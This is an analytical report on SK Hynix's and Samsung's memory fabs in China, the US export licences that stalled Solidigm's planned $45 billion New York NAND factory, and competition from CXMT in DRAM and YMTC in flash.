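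Solidigm depends on Dalian for its flash and sells every drive it can make, according to TechSpot's *SK hynix reportedly offers to build a NAND fab in the US* (2026). A week later, TechSpot reported in *SK hynix will build a US fab for Solidigm* (2026) that Solidigm's present capacity barely covers its projected needs. To grow with its own technology, Solidigm must therefore get more out of Dalian or build another factory.

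### Converting the existing lines

The conversion would take Dalian's current lines from 192 layers to 240 or more. If the reported permission for up to 240 layers is real, it covers only the plan's minimum, and SK Hynix would need a new approval to go higher.

A count of 240 layers fits Intel's design well, because it equals five of Intel's 48-layer decks. Solidigm also seems to be staying with floating gates. At the Computex trade show in 2026, Avi Shetty, who leads Solidigm's AI solutions business, said the company planned to develop fifth and sixth generations of floating-gate flash, according to TechSpot. That makes it less likely that SK Hynix will bring its own 238-layer design to Dalian.

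Keeping the 48-layer decks would limit what the conversion can achieve. Each wafer would need five deep etches instead of four. If etching is the bottleneck and each etch takes as long as before, the same machines can process only 80% as many wafers. Each wafer has 25% more layers, so the line's total storage output would be

0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0 times the old output.

SK Hynix's Dalian factory would gain nothing from the extra layers until it got more etchers. Samsung gains more from its conversion in Xi'an because each deep etch there goes through slightly more layers than before. SK Hynix could do better with taller decks, faster etchers or more closely packed cells. It could also save some money by using fewer wafers to make the same amount of storage. But a large increase in output would probably take additional American machines, and SK Hynix's annual licence limits how many it can import.

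SK Hynix may also ask to develop chips with more than 300 layers in Dalian. This would help it prepare for production in the United States, according to 凤凰网's account of the Reuters report. This makes sense because an American factory that opened around 2030 would need a newer process than the one Dalian is moving to now, and Solidigm has no other factory where it could test one. SK Hynix makes 321-layer flash in Korea, but that flash uses charge-trap cells, so adopting it in America would mean abandoning Solidigm's technology.

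US officials could find this request harder to approve than the conversion, because SK Hynix would be creating a new generation of technology in China instead of bringing in one that already exists elsewhere. There is no report that the company has formally applied.

### Filling Mod B

SK Hynix completed Mod B in 2023, during a slump in the memory market, and only partly equipped it. Much of the floor is still free, and Solidigm has applied for licences to fill it.

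Adding machines to Mod B would increase wafer output, regardless of the number of layers. In August, Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix to expand production capacity in China* relayed a claim that the factory's second phase could raise local production by 50%. The conversion can't raise production that much just by adding layers, even with all the etchers it needs.

In October, SK Hynix denied that it was seeking to expand capacity in Mod B, according to *World's most valuable memory chip maker to US* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com. The company argued that filling an existing clean room adds no capacity, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). That argument holds only if capacity means floor space, not wafers. At the same time, SK Hynix was telling the Commerce Department that higher production in Dalian would help pay for an American factory.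 It is hard to see how Mod B could produce that money without adding wafer capacity.

News reports often treat everything SK Hynix wants in Dalian as one request. There are at least four, and they had reached different stages by early December:

| Request | What it would change | Reported US position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convert existing lines to 240 layers | Newer chips, more storage per wafer | Permission for up to 240 layers, according to one unnamed person |
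| Develop chips with more than 300 layers | A new generation of technology | No known application |
| Fill the rest of Mod B | More wafers | Not granted by 4 December; no formal refusal reported |
| Keep the factory running in 2027 | Parts and replacement machines | Still under negotiation in early November |

The Treasury Department would also have to waive US restrictions on investment in China before SK Hynix could buy the Mod B machines, AsiaOne reports. These restrictions apply to American companies, and presumably cover this project because Solidigm runs it. When company representatives asked, Treasury officials said they would wait for the Commerce Department's decision.

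### An American factory in exchange

The talks over an American factory began well. In late August 2026, Solidigm's co-chief executive, Richard Chin, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. A person familiar with the meeting told Reuters that the officials seemed excited about having a flash factory in the United States and eager to reach an agreement.

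On September 16, SK Hynix said it had made no decision about working with Intel or making memory chips in the US (Kan, 2026, *SK hynix denies US production rumors linked to Intel*). Two days later, *Solidigm weighs first US NAND fab, explores upstate New York* (Wang, 2026) reported that Solidigm was considering its first American flash factory and that upstate New York was a leading candidate.

In mid-October, Reuters reported that SK Hynix would fund the American factory only if Washington let it send more American equipment to Dalian. According to one source, whose reasons 권 relayed, more output from Dalian would help pay for the new factory and give Solidigm more flash to sell until that factory was ready.

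On 28 October, *SK Hynix's Solidigm ties US$45B US NAND fab to Washington nod* (Chen, 2026) relayed a figure of $45 billion for the plan. Reuters later said that this would pay for two factories in Marcy, a town in Oneida County, and that the total could reach $100 billion over time. Even $45 billion is a large sum for Solidigm, although $22.5 billion per factory is only about a sixth of the average cost of the fabs that Samsung and SK Hynix announced in Korea in June.

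On 3 November, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was holding up the licences. Solidigm executives had met its officials nearly ten times since late August and rewritten the applications several times with the department's help. Kessler hadn't softened his opposition. Leland Miller, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, told Reuters that nothing would happen without "a green light from the White House". The White House didn't immediately comment.

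Anthony Picente, who heads the Oneida County government, said he hoped for an answer within a couple of weeks. A long delay would be expensive, because construction of a chip factory has to begin by 31 December 2026 to qualify for a federal tax credit covering 35% of eligible investment. If all $45 billion were eligible, the credit would be worth almost $16 billion.

The credit also gave SK Hynix a reason to have Solidigm fill Mod B in Dalian before the New York factory opened. A company that claims the credit may have to repay it if it materially expands advanced chip production in China in the ten years after the American factory enters service.

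Solidigm told New York officials on 3 December that it was withdrawing, and Reuters reported the decision the next day. The county executive's office said the company had ended its option to lease the land in Marcy, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026).

A spokesperson for New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, blamed the federal government, telling Reuters it was unfortunate that the Trump administration "could not clear a path to support this investment", according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). Picente said that Solidigm still needed licences and couldn't get everything in place "to commit to this site, or to any site, at this time".

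Solidigm said it was exploring possible locations around the world and had made no decision. It had used almost the same words in late October, when the New York plan was still under consideration. The Commerce Department didn't immediately respond to Reuters, so the federal government's side of the story comes mostly from unnamed people describing private meetings.

### Did the licences decide it?

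The direct evidence about Solidigm's reasons comes from very few people. A subheading in TechSpot's *Solidigm has scrapped its $45 billion NAND plant in New York* (2026) attributes two reasons to the company, stalled licences and a cooling flash market, but Solidigm's published statement gives no reasons. Reuters got both from one unnamed person. Its first version of the story, which The Korea Times carried as *SK hynix drops $45 billion NAND factory plan in upstate New York* (2026), presented them side by side. The updated version put the licences first and said the market "also contributed". Hochul and Picente both pointed to Washington, but they had worked hard to win the factory and had little reason to dwell on anything that New York or the company could have done differently.

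The main evidence that the licences led Solidigm to withdraw is the order of events. Its condition had been public since October, it held repeated meetings to get the approval, and it withdrew when the approval still hadn't come and the tax credit was about to expire. Because construction was due to start by the end of December, a delay had much the same effect as a formal refusal.

The claim that Solidigm needed money from Dalian is weaker. SK Hynix and Solidigm sold $13.5 billion of enterprise SSDs in the third quarter, and Dalian makes about 40–45% of SK Hynix's flash. If Dalian accounted for the same share of those sales, its drives brought in roughly $5.4–6.1 billion. Increasing those sales by half would add $11–12 billion a year, or $8–9 billion if prices fell by a quarter, as TrendForce expects. At the lower prices, the extra sales would take about five years to reach $45 billion,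 before subtracting the cost of making the drives or equipping Mod B. Dalian's real share of the enterprise business may be higher, since Solidigm specialises in it, but the extra sales would still cover only part of the $45 billion during construction.

SK Hynix could probably have paid for the factory without them. The $45 billion project would be spread over many years, and around the time the talks were stalling, the company pledged to return $75 billion to shareholders, according to a Korea Times headline linked from Nam's article. But it also has enormous commitments in Korea, so the condition was probably both a bargaining position and a financial need.

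Solidigm had also considered selling shares to the public as early as 2027 to help pay for American production. SK Hynix had already halted the review of that plan on 23 October, citing market conditions and share prices. South Korean authorities had raised concerns that the sale could harm SK Hynix's shareholders, who own Solidigm indirectly and would have had to share its profits with new investors. According to another headline linked from Nam's article, SK Hynix's shares held up during a sell-off in AI stocks after it dropped the idea, which suggests that its investors were relieved.

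Solidigm kept negotiating over New York for six weeks after the share sale ended, so the end of the sale alone doesn't explain the withdrawal. But it made the project more dependent on Dalian's earnings and on SK Hynix's willingness to pay. The outlook for those earnings was also getting worse. In October, Walt Coon of the research firm TechInsights still expected the flash market to stay tight for the next few years, but by November prices were falling in every product category, according to TrendForce.

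The market gave SK Hynix a good reason to hesitate over the New York factory, even if it believed in the long-term demand. The factory would have opened around 2030, and SK Hynix expects memory chips in general to stay scarce until at least then, according to a headline on TechSpot. If that forecast is right, production would have started just as the shortage was ending. A fall in prices in 2027 shouldn't matter much to a factory opening that late, but it would have reduced the profits available for construction.

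SK Hynix had other ways to show Washington that it was investing in America. It had broken ground on a plant in Indiana that will package high-bandwidth memory, and was reportedly discussing a lease of part of Intel's planned factory in Ohio. Neither project would necessarily replace New York as a source of flash memory, but both could ease the political pressure, including the threat of tariffs on companies that didn't expand US manufacturing.

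If the Commerce Department had approved the Mod B machines in early November, Solidigm would most likely have kept the Marcy option and tried to start construction before the tax deadline. The approval would have given it more flash to sell immediately and met the condition it had set. It is much less certain that Solidigm would have spent the full $45 billion, since prices were falling, the share sale had been cancelled, and it could have started with one building and postponed the second.

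Dropping New York also leaves SK Hynix with less to offer in return for the Mod B licences. Unless it finds another American site, it will have to persuade Kessler with the argument about empty floor space that he has already heard. The conversion to 240 layers can go ahead without Mod B, but if Solidigm keeps its 48-layer decks and can't import more etchers, Dalian may make newer chips but not much more storage.

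## What is happening to DRAM in Wuxi, and where does CXMT come in?

Wuxi is the only one of the three factories that makes RAM, so the Tom's Hardware headline about RAM and CXMT would have fit only that plant. But SK Hynix had finished upgrading Wuxi by January 2026, nine months before the Reuters report. The plant now makes DRAM that is probably about one generation newer than CXMT's. Another upgrade would be much harder because newer DRAM relies more on EUV machines, which manufacturers can't ship to China.

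### An upgrade that is already finished

DRAM makers call their recent generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest. All six belong to the "10-nanometre class", but the names no longer correspond to any one measurement on the chip.

SK Hynix announced in January 2024 that it would convert its Wuxi factory from 1z to 1a, and the conversion took two years. By January 2026, the factory was processing 180,000–190,000 wafers a month, about 90% of them with 1a, according to an ETNews report that the chip industry forum SemiWiki (2026) carries in rough English. Wang also reported the completion in *SK Hynix reportedly completes 1a DRAM upgrade at Wuxi plant in China*, though perhaps from the same ETNews report.

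When SK Hynix introduced 1a in 2021, it expected about 25% more chips from each wafer than with 1z. If Wuxi achieves that gain on 90% of its wafers, its chip output has risen by about 22% without extra wafers. The conversion also lets the factory make more DDR5, the current standard for PC and server memory.

The upgrade looks cheap. Wuxi received 581 billion won (about $385 million) in 2025, 102% more than in 2024. SK Hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its Nasdaq share sale, puts the company's total spending on property, plant and equipment that year at 27.5 trillion won. Wuxi therefore received only about 2% of the total, although it makes more than a third of the company's DRAM. That share may be too low if the Wuxi figure leaves out machines that SK Hynix moved there from its Korean factories. The company also sent ageing machines from China to Korea, according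 to a JoongAng Ilbo report relayed by TrendForce.

The older estimates of Wuxi's share of SK Hynix's DRAM, 40% and 48%, are out of date. In *SK hynix’s Chongqing Sale Plan Signals a Global Production Reset* (2026), TrendForce estimates that China accounted for 35–40% of the company's DRAM production in 2025 and forecasts that it will account for 30–35% of capacity in 2026. Production and capacity are slightly different measures, but a falling share makes sense because SK Hynix began processing wafers at a new Korean fab, M15X, in early 2026. Wuxi's share can therefore shrink even if its output doesn't.

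There seems to have been no news of a further upgrade at Wuxi in the second half of 2026. In August, TrendForce reported that the plant was still making DRAM, but the news that month was about other sites. SK Hynix was considering selling a stake in its chip packaging plant in Chongqing, and its board approved 54.3 trillion won for two new fabs in Korea. The prospectus's table of major planned projects also omits Wuxi, though it covers new clean rooms and might leave out a refit of existing lines. ETNews expected SK Hynix to carry out the next round of upgrades, to 1c, at its fabs in Icheon, Korea.

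### Why the wafers have to visit Korea

DRAM cells aren't stacked in layers like flash cells, so each new generation needs finer patterns. The deep-ultraviolet machines allowed in China print with 193 nm light, while EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and can print much finer detail in one exposure.

Deep-ultraviolet machines can still produce very fine patterns if engineers print and etch the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. The American company Micron made its versions of 1a and 1b this way, without EUV. Each extra pass takes time and requires more etching and deposition equipment, and small alignment errors add up.

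SK Hynix chose EUV for 1a from the start. Asia Business Daily's *Early Completion of Icheon M16 Plant* reported in 2021 that SK Hynix would begin making 1a with EUV in Korea that year. ETNews reports that for 1a chips made in Wuxi, the company now does the EUV steps in Korea and the rest in China. The alternative was to develop a version of 1a without EUV, which would have required more passes on other machines, many of them American and subject to the same licences.

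ETNews doesn't describe the journey in detail. Presumably workers in Wuxi process a wafer up to the layer that needs EUV, seal it in a clean container and send it to Korea. Engineers there would have to develop the light-sensitive coating soon after exposing the wafer. They probably also etch the pattern into the wafer before sending it back.

At 90% of Wuxi's capacity, 162,000–171,000 wafers a month would have to make the trip. If each wafer makes one round trip, that is about 5,500 wafers a day in each direction, or 220 standard carriers of 25 wafers. ETNews mentions the added complexity and transport cost, but there is no published figure for either.

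At 2026 prices, the cost of air freight is unlikely to be the main problem. Delays, contamination and damage matter more. SK Hynix took 29% of a DRAM market worth about $200 billion in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint's figures in 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. If Wuxi earned 30–35% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue, in line with its share of capacity, each of its wafers brought in over $30,000. The real figure could be well below that, since the company's revenue includes HBM, but a carrier of 25 wafers would still be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

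The tighter limit is time on the EUV machines. A recent machine can expose around 160 wafers an hour in ideal conditions. At two-thirds of that rate, it would expose about 77,000 a month, so Wuxi's wafers would occupy two or three machines if they need EUV for one layer. Those machines couldn't be used for SK Hynix's newest chips at the same time.

Newer generations use EUV for more layers. If Wuxi moved to a process with four such layers, its wafers would occupy eight or nine EUV machines in Korea and make up to four round trips. Doing several layers per trip would mean also doing the steps between them in Korea, and at some point it becomes simpler to make the whole wafer there. This is probably why 1c is going to Icheon, and it makes even 1b an unattractive next step for Wuxi.

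The arrangement also depends on politics. SK Hynix needs its annual US licence to keep Wuxi's other American machines supplied, and it needs unfinished wafers to keep crossing two borders without trouble.

### No HBM, but better prices for ordinary DRAM

There is no sign that SK Hynix makes HBM in Wuxi. The company uses its 1b process for the DRAM chips in HBM4, its newest HBM, and will probably use 1c for the next generation, according to a Chosun Daily report that TrendForce relayed. Both processes are newer than Wuxi's.

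The prospectus lists Wuxi's two fabs, which opened in 2006 and 2019, only as DRAM fabs. HBM is a kind of DRAM, so the list alone doesn't show whether they make it. But the prospectus describes M15X as mainly for HBM and high-performance DRAM, and says the advanced packaging plants are in Korea and Indiana. SK Hynix does use a packaging plant in Wuxi, a joint venture in which it owns 45%, but the prospectus doesn't connect that plant with HBM. According to ETNews, SK Hynix makes general-purpose DRAM in China and its most advanced DRAM in Korea.

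Wuxi still profits from HBM because HBM takes up so much factory capacity. A common rule of thumb is that HBM needs three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of data. By that rule, if a company moves 20% of its DRAM wafers to HBM, its output of ordinary DRAM falls by 20%, and its total output in bits, including HBM, falls by about 13%. If demand for ordinary DRAM stays the same, its price rises, even for chips from a factory that makes no HBM.

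SK Hynix attributes the higher price of ordinary DRAM to the industry's shift of capacity to HBM, to demand for server memory, and to PC and phone makers that want more memory for AI features. Its prospectus cites the research firm Gartner, which found that the average price was 45% higher in the fourth quarter of 2025 than a year earlier and forecast a 198% rise for the second quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, DRAM of all kinds cost an average of $1.90 per gigabit, according to 박. At that price, the 16 GB of memory in a typical laptop would cost over $240.

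In June 2026, some buyers filed a lawsuit in California against SK Hynix and two other memory makers, alleging that the companies had coordinated production cuts and the move to HBM to push up prices. SK Hynix plans to fight the case, which is at an early stage. The Wuxi factory benefits from the shortage whether or not the allegation is true.

Gasgoo's *CXMT Unveils the Aggressive Expansion of Domestic Memory Chips* reported in May that CXMT's DDR5 and LPDDR5X, the equivalent memory for phones, were also benefiting because other makers had moved capacity to HBM. The Korean companies' success in HBM has therefore helped fund their main Chinese competitor in DRAM.

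### How big CXMT has become

In the first half of 2026, CXMT made a net profit of 77.6 billion yuan, compared with a loss of 2.3 billion a year earlier, and its revenue grew almost tenfold to 150.3 billion. These unaudited figures come from *2026 年半年度报告摘要* (2026), the half-year report of CXMT's listed parent company, 长鑫科技. In the third quarter, revenue rose to 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) and profit was about 54 billion, according to 陳 (2026), in *長鑫存儲季度利潤540億 上市後首份業績亮眼*, and other accounts.

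Higher prices explain most of this growth. CXMT's third-quarter revenue was 7.1 times as high as a year earlier, but the whole DRAM market was 4.7 times as large, so CXMT's revenue would have almost quintupled even if its market share had not changed. Its share rose to about 1.5 times its level a year earlier. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's chief executive, Cao Kanyu, credits new capacity and better yields as well as prices.

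The DRAM shortage is so severe that even older DRAM is extremely profitable. CXMT kept almost 90% of its third-quarter revenue after manufacturing costs. SK Hynix's equivalent margin was 79% in the first quarter, but DRAM prices kept rising after that, so the comparison doesn't mean that CXMT makes chips more cheaply.

CXMT's share of the world market has roughly doubled in a year. Counterpoint puts it at 9% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier. Samsung had 38%, SK Hynix 29% and Micron 21%. Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) gives a similar rise, from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% in the first quarter of 2026. *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* (王, 2026) cites Omdia's estimate of 7.67% for the fourth quarter of 2025.

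CXMT's share has recently slipped, though. It was 10% in the second quarter, and Counterpoint thinks it could fall further as the other makers sell more HBM4. CXMT's revenue grew 19% in the third quarter, but SK Hynix's DRAM revenue grew over 40%.

CXMT has three fabs in Hefei and Beijing and the world's fourth-largest DRAM capacity, according to Yicai's *Memory Chip Giant CXMT Gets Final Nod for Chinese Mainland’s Largest IPO*. At $1.90 a gigabit, CXMT's $17.8 billion in sales comes to about 9.4 billion gigabits. If each square millimetre of a CXMT wafer holds 0.3 gigabits, as a study of one of its newer chips found, and 80% of the wafer becomes working chips, CXMT would need roughly 184,000 wafers a month, about as many as Wuxi processes. The true number is probably higher, because CXMT also makes older chips that hold less data.

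The company used about 96% of its capacity in 2025, before the boom peaked, so further growth depends mainly on new machines and better processes.

It has money for both. CXMT listed its shares in Shanghai on 27 July 2026. It had planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan, but the offer price implied 57.9 billion, according to China Daily's *Chinese chipmaker sets Shanghai IPO price* (2026). 곽's *中 CXMT, 3분기 매출 600%대 급증 전망…최대 4000억 자사주 매입* (2026) reports that the final amount may have reached 66.6 billion. On the first day, the share price rose from 8.66 yuan to 49, which valued the company at about 3.28 trillion yuan, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Lists on the STAR Market* (2026). That rise benefited shareholders but gave CXMT no extra money to invest. The company now earns nearly as much in one quarter as it raised in the listing, so its profits matter more for expansion.

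State-owned shareholders, including a national chip fund and companies owned by local governments, held at least 28% of CXMT just before the listing. Such investors may be willing to keep funding factories when DRAM prices fall, which private shareholders are often unwilling to do. But SK Hynix has more to spend. Its profit of $26.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 was over three times CXMT's profit in the third quarter.

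### How far behind CXMT's technology is

CXMT appears to be about three generations behind the newest Korean DRAM, though the best available evidence is second-hand. K Research, an anonymous Chinese compilation, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which analysed a CXMT memory chip from a phone with Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro Max processor. SemiAnalysis used X-rays to estimate the chip's density at 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre and matched it to CXMT's G4 process. That is roughly the level of the big makers' 1z process, which dates from 2019.

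G4 is CXMT's own fourth generation of DRAM, while the Korean companies' fourth generation in the 10-nanometre class is 1a. A claim that CXMT makes "fourth-generation" DRAM can therefore be true without meaning that its technology matches the Wuxi factory's.

| Maker and site | Newest DRAM process | HBM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung, Korea | 1c | HBM4, using 1c |
| SK Hynix, Korea | 1c | HBM4, using 1b |
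| SK Hynix, Wuxi | 1a | None reported |
| CXMT, Hefei and Beijing | G4, roughly 1z | Early production |

SK Hynix's 1c DRAM process is already used in products. TechInsights' *SK hynix D1c DRAM Node Analysis* found a chip made with it in a DDR5 memory module and described the company's use of EUV as a key advantage.

CXMT looks closer to its rivals in chip performance than in process technology. Yicai reported in July that the company had LPDDR5X running at 10,667 megabits a second, the top speed of that standard, and that its prices were close to SK Hynix's for equivalent chips. A month earlier, K Research found that CXMT was only supplying samples at that speed and was mass-producing a 9,600-megabit version. A phone maker may not care which process a chip uses if it is fast enough. The older process mainly hurts CXMT, because it gets less memory from each wafer.

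CXMT is further behind in HBM. Gasgoo reported that it started mass production in early 2026, but K Research wrote in June that CXMT had HBM3 samples and was aiming for mass production that year. At the end of October, 陳 reported that CXMT planned to mass-produce the next version, HBM3E, within two months. SK Hynix brought HBM3E to market in 2024. 陳 also puts CXMT's current "capacity" at only 20–30%. This may be a garbled reference to yield, which would mean that 70–80% of the stacks are faulty.

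Because CXMT lacks access to EUV and the best deep-ultraviolet machines, each new generation takes it longer to develop and costs more. Micron's experience suggests that CXMT could reach something like 1a or even 1b without EUV, but Micron had unrestricted access to the other machines it needed. CXMT also can't copy SK Hynix's solution, because it has no factory abroad to do the EUV steps in.

### Does Wuxi's upgrade answer CXMT?

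SK Hynix takes CXMT seriously. In its prospectus, it names CXMT as a major competitor in DRAM, alongside Samsung and Micron, but lists no Chinese competitors in flash. Still, CXMT probably wasn't the main reason for the Wuxi conversion. SK Hynix announced the conversion in January 2024, well over a year before CXMT reached 5% of the market, and it needed a newer process in Wuxi anyway to make DDR5 at a reasonable cost.

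CXMT hadn't pushed SK Hynix out of China by early 2026, either. In the first quarter, SK Hynix's Chinese sales offices brought in almost five times as much revenue as a year earlier, and their share of the company's total revenue rose from 15% to 24%. These figures include flash, and some of the chips may go to foreign companies with factories in China. Buyers were also taking whatever memory they could get, so it's hard to tell from these figures which company customers would choose if both had chips to spare.

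The upgrade will matter more when DRAM prices fall. If Wuxi had stayed on 1z, it would be making roughly the same generation of DRAM as CXMT, a competitor with state shareholders and a strong claim on Chinese customers. With 1a, it gets more chips from each wafer, and sending wafers to Korea and back probably costs much less than the extra chips are worth. I think the conversion is therefore a good defence against CXMT for the next few years, even if SK Hynix didn't intend it mainly as one.

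This defence is temporary, however. CXMT plans a 15 nm process, G5, for the second half of 2026, according to K Research. If G5 works in volume production, it could remove most of Wuxi's lead, and SK Hynix has announced nothing newer than 1a for the plant. SK Hynix is putting its newest processes and its HBM, which CXMT will find much harder to match, in Korea. Wuxi could still make money from ordinary DRAM after losing its lead, but only while there is enough demand for both its chips and CXMT's.

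## How strong is the competition from YMTC?

YMTC is now the largest supplier of flash memory in China and the third-largest in the world by storage shipped. Its newest chips have about as many layers as the ones Samsung is introducing in Xi'an, and its output is growing faster than either Korean company's. Its main weakness is in data centre drives, the market that the Korean upgrades mostly serve.

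### Market shares in China and the world

Reuters took its figures for the Chinese flash market from Omdia. 권 and 凤凰网 both relay them, with YMTC, not CXMT, in first place.

| Supplier | Share in 2025 | Share in Q2 2026 | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YMTC | 28% | 38.5% | +10.5 |
| Samsung | 36% | 33.5% | –2.5 |
| SK Hynix | 20% | 17% | –3 |
| All others | 16% | 11% | –5 |

These shares presumably measure sales to customers in China, wherever the chips were made. They would include a Samsung chip made in Korea and sold to a Chinese phone maker, but not one made in Xi'an and sold to an American cloud company. It's unclear from the accounts whether Omdia counted revenue or storage capacity. The accounts also compare one quarter with a whole year, so YMTC's rise was probably less sudden than it looks.

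Almost half of YMTC's gain came from companies other than Samsung and SK Hynix, including Micron, whose products China barred from critical infrastructure in 2023.

Counterpoint put YMTC's share of world flash shipments in the second quarter at 14%, measured in bits, behind Samsung's 25% and SK Hynix's 22%, according to China Economic Review's *China’s YMTC takes place among global top three flash-memory suppliers* (2026). YMTC's share reached 16% in the third quarter, up from 12% a year earlier, 권 (2026) reports in *中 YMTC, 낸드 물량서 'SK하이닉스' 앞지르나…'청주 19조'로 맞선다*. YMTC's shipments grew about 50% over that year, the fastest of the six large makers, according to the same article.

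The two sets of shares give a rough idea of how much the Korean companies depend on Chinese customers. If YMTC sold all its flash in China, the Chinese market would be about 36% of the world's (14 ÷ 38.5), and Samsung would be selling nearly half of its flash there. These are upper limits, because any exports by YMTC would make the Chinese market smaller.

YMTC does less well by revenue than by shipments. 박 (2026), in *삼성·SK하이닉스 낸드 양강…中 YMTC, 키옥시아 제치고 3위*, reported that it ranked fifth by revenue in the second quarter because it sells mostly cheaper consumer products. Counterpoint's later figures showed a stronger position, with YMTC level with Kioxia at 14% of revenue, according to 권 (2026), in *中 YMTC 낸드 성장세 거세...日 키옥시아 따라잡고 삼성·하닉 추격*. But in the third quarter YMTC shipped 16% of the world's flash and earned 13% of the revenue, while Samsung shipped 24% and earned 28%. Samsung therefore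 earned over 40% more per bit than YMTC.

Much of that gap comes from enterprise SSDs. The five largest suppliers had almost 93% of that market in the third quarter, and YMTC wasn't among them. It can't reach server customers outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC breaks into the top three NAND makers for the first time*.

### What YMTC makes

YMTC mainly produces flash with 160 and 232 layers. It also makes a 294-layer product in small quantities and plans to make chips with more than 300, according to 권's account of the Reuters report.

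| Site | Mostly makes now | Next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung, Xi'an | 236 layers, plus remaining 128-layer lines | 286 layers, with a target of 40,000–50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 |
| SK Hynix, Dalian | 192 layers | 240 layers or more |
| YMTC, Wuhan | 160 and 232 layers | 294 layers in small quantities, then more than 300 |

YMTC's best high-volume flash therefore has about as many layers as Xi'an's and more than Dalian's. Samsung could pull ahead in 2027 if V9 arrives on schedule and YMTC's 294-layer product stays scarce.

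TweakTown lists YMTC's newest flash at 267 layers instead of 294 and describes it as already in mass production. Both numbers probably refer to the same chip. Flash makers add some layers that store no data, for instance at the edges of a deck, where cells work less reliably, so 294 may be the total and 267 the number in use. "Mass production" can also mean only that customers can buy the chip, even if YMTC makes it in small quantities.

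Layer counts can mislead for reasons other than dummy layers. Samsung's V7 had 38% more layers than V6, but its products stored 56% more data per square millimetre, partly because Samsung had moved the control circuits beneath the cells. Chips with similar layer counts can also differ in cost because they need different numbers of deep etches. Samsung's 236-layer V8 needs two, while a 240-layer chip made in Dalian would need five if Solidigm keeps its 48-layer decks.

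Even storage per chip can be misleading, since chips can differ greatly in size. YMTC sells a one-terabit chip with three bits per cell and a two-terabit chip with four, according to Club386's *This Chinese NAND maker just overtook Sandisk and Micron*. The one-terabit chip has the same capacity as Samsung's first V9 chip, but that doesn't show which company gets more storage from a wafer, how many of the chips work, or how long the cells last.

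### Making one chip from two wafers

YMTC makes the memory cells and the control circuits on separate wafers and then joins them, a method it calls Xtacking. Samsung builds both on one wafer in V9. In outline, bonding works like this:

1. One production line makes the control circuits on a wafer, much as it would make ordinary logic chips.
2. Another line builds the memory on a second wafer, with the same films, deep holes and metal sheets as other 3D flash.
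3. Machines cover both wafers with an insulator, set small copper pads into it, and polish the surfaces until they are flat to within a few nanometres.
4. A bonding machine turns one wafer over and lines up its pads with those on the other. The treated insulators stick together on contact, and gentle heating makes the copper expand and fuse, which connects the circuits to the memory.
5. The factory thins the back of the memory wafer, adds the outside connections, and cuts the pair into chips.

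Making the control circuits on a separate wafer keeps them away from the heat and stress of building hundreds of layers. Engineers can also choose a faster process for the circuits, and the factory can make both wafers at the same time.

The drawbacks are an extra wafer, extra machines and a combined risk of faults. If 95% of the memory chips and 97% of the control circuits work, and faults occur independently, only 92% of the pairs will work even if the bonding is perfect. The factory joins whole wafers, so it can't avoid pairing some good parts with faulty ones.

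Other makers are also adopting bonding. Samsung plans to use it for V10, and SK Hynix for its 375-layer flash, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína korlátozza a memóriachip-tervezés exportját* (2026). Kioxia and SanDisk already use their own version. The article dates SK Hynix's mass production to the first half of 2025, but the first half of 2027 is more likely, because SK Hynix only unveiled the chip in August 2026 and the article also misdates an October 2026 Chinese announcement to 2024.

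YMTC was early to use a method that its larger rivals now want for their next generation of chips. That is a technical achievement for a company founded in 2016, and it gives YMTC patents that those rivals may need.

### The patent licences and China's draft rule

Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly signed patent licences with YMTC, according to DIGITIMES's *中國擬限制NAND技術出口 衝擊三星、SK海力士與長存專利合作* (2026). HardverFokusz.hu describes negotiations over cross-licences, which let each side use the other's patents. Neither account gives terms or presents the deals as confirmed.

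A patent licence is mainly a promise not to sue. Samsung can develop its own bonding process and still need a licence, because YMTC's patents may cover steps that Samsung worked out independently.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to the commerce ministry's explanation, reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). The restricted group would include flash and DRAM design, which the draft lists under AI chips. Products made with the listed technologies are exempt, so the rule wouldn't stop anyone from exporting chips or SSDs.

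HardverFokusz.hu reports that a flash design would need an export licence to leave China if it used wafer bonding, transferred data at 1.5 gigabits a second or more, or stored at least 8 gigabits per square millimetre. Almost any modern flash design would need a licence under these rules. V9 transfers data at more than twice the speed threshold, and even Samsung's V7 products exceeded the density threshold.

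China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), explicitly counts licensing intellectual property for use abroad as an export. Since 16 October, companies have had to register such exports before making them, and also register any they had started but not completed. This could cover the reported deals with Samsung and SK Hynix, depending on whether a signed multi-year licence counts as complete.

The draft exempts technology that has entered the public domain, for example through academic papers. Patents are published too, but their owners keep exclusive rights, so the exemption may not apply to them. The draft also offers automatic approval when a company licenses biomedical technology abroad without selling it, but the published summary doesn't offer the same for memory. Xinhua, the state news agency, lists joint research using foreign resources among the AI-related cases that would get automatic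 approval, which might help if YMTC and a Korean company developed something together.

Provincial authorities would have 30 working days to assess an application and another 15 to issue the licence after the parties sign a contract. But Downing (2026) warns in *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* that the process would let Beijing delay or refuse a deal that Samsung needs for its next product.

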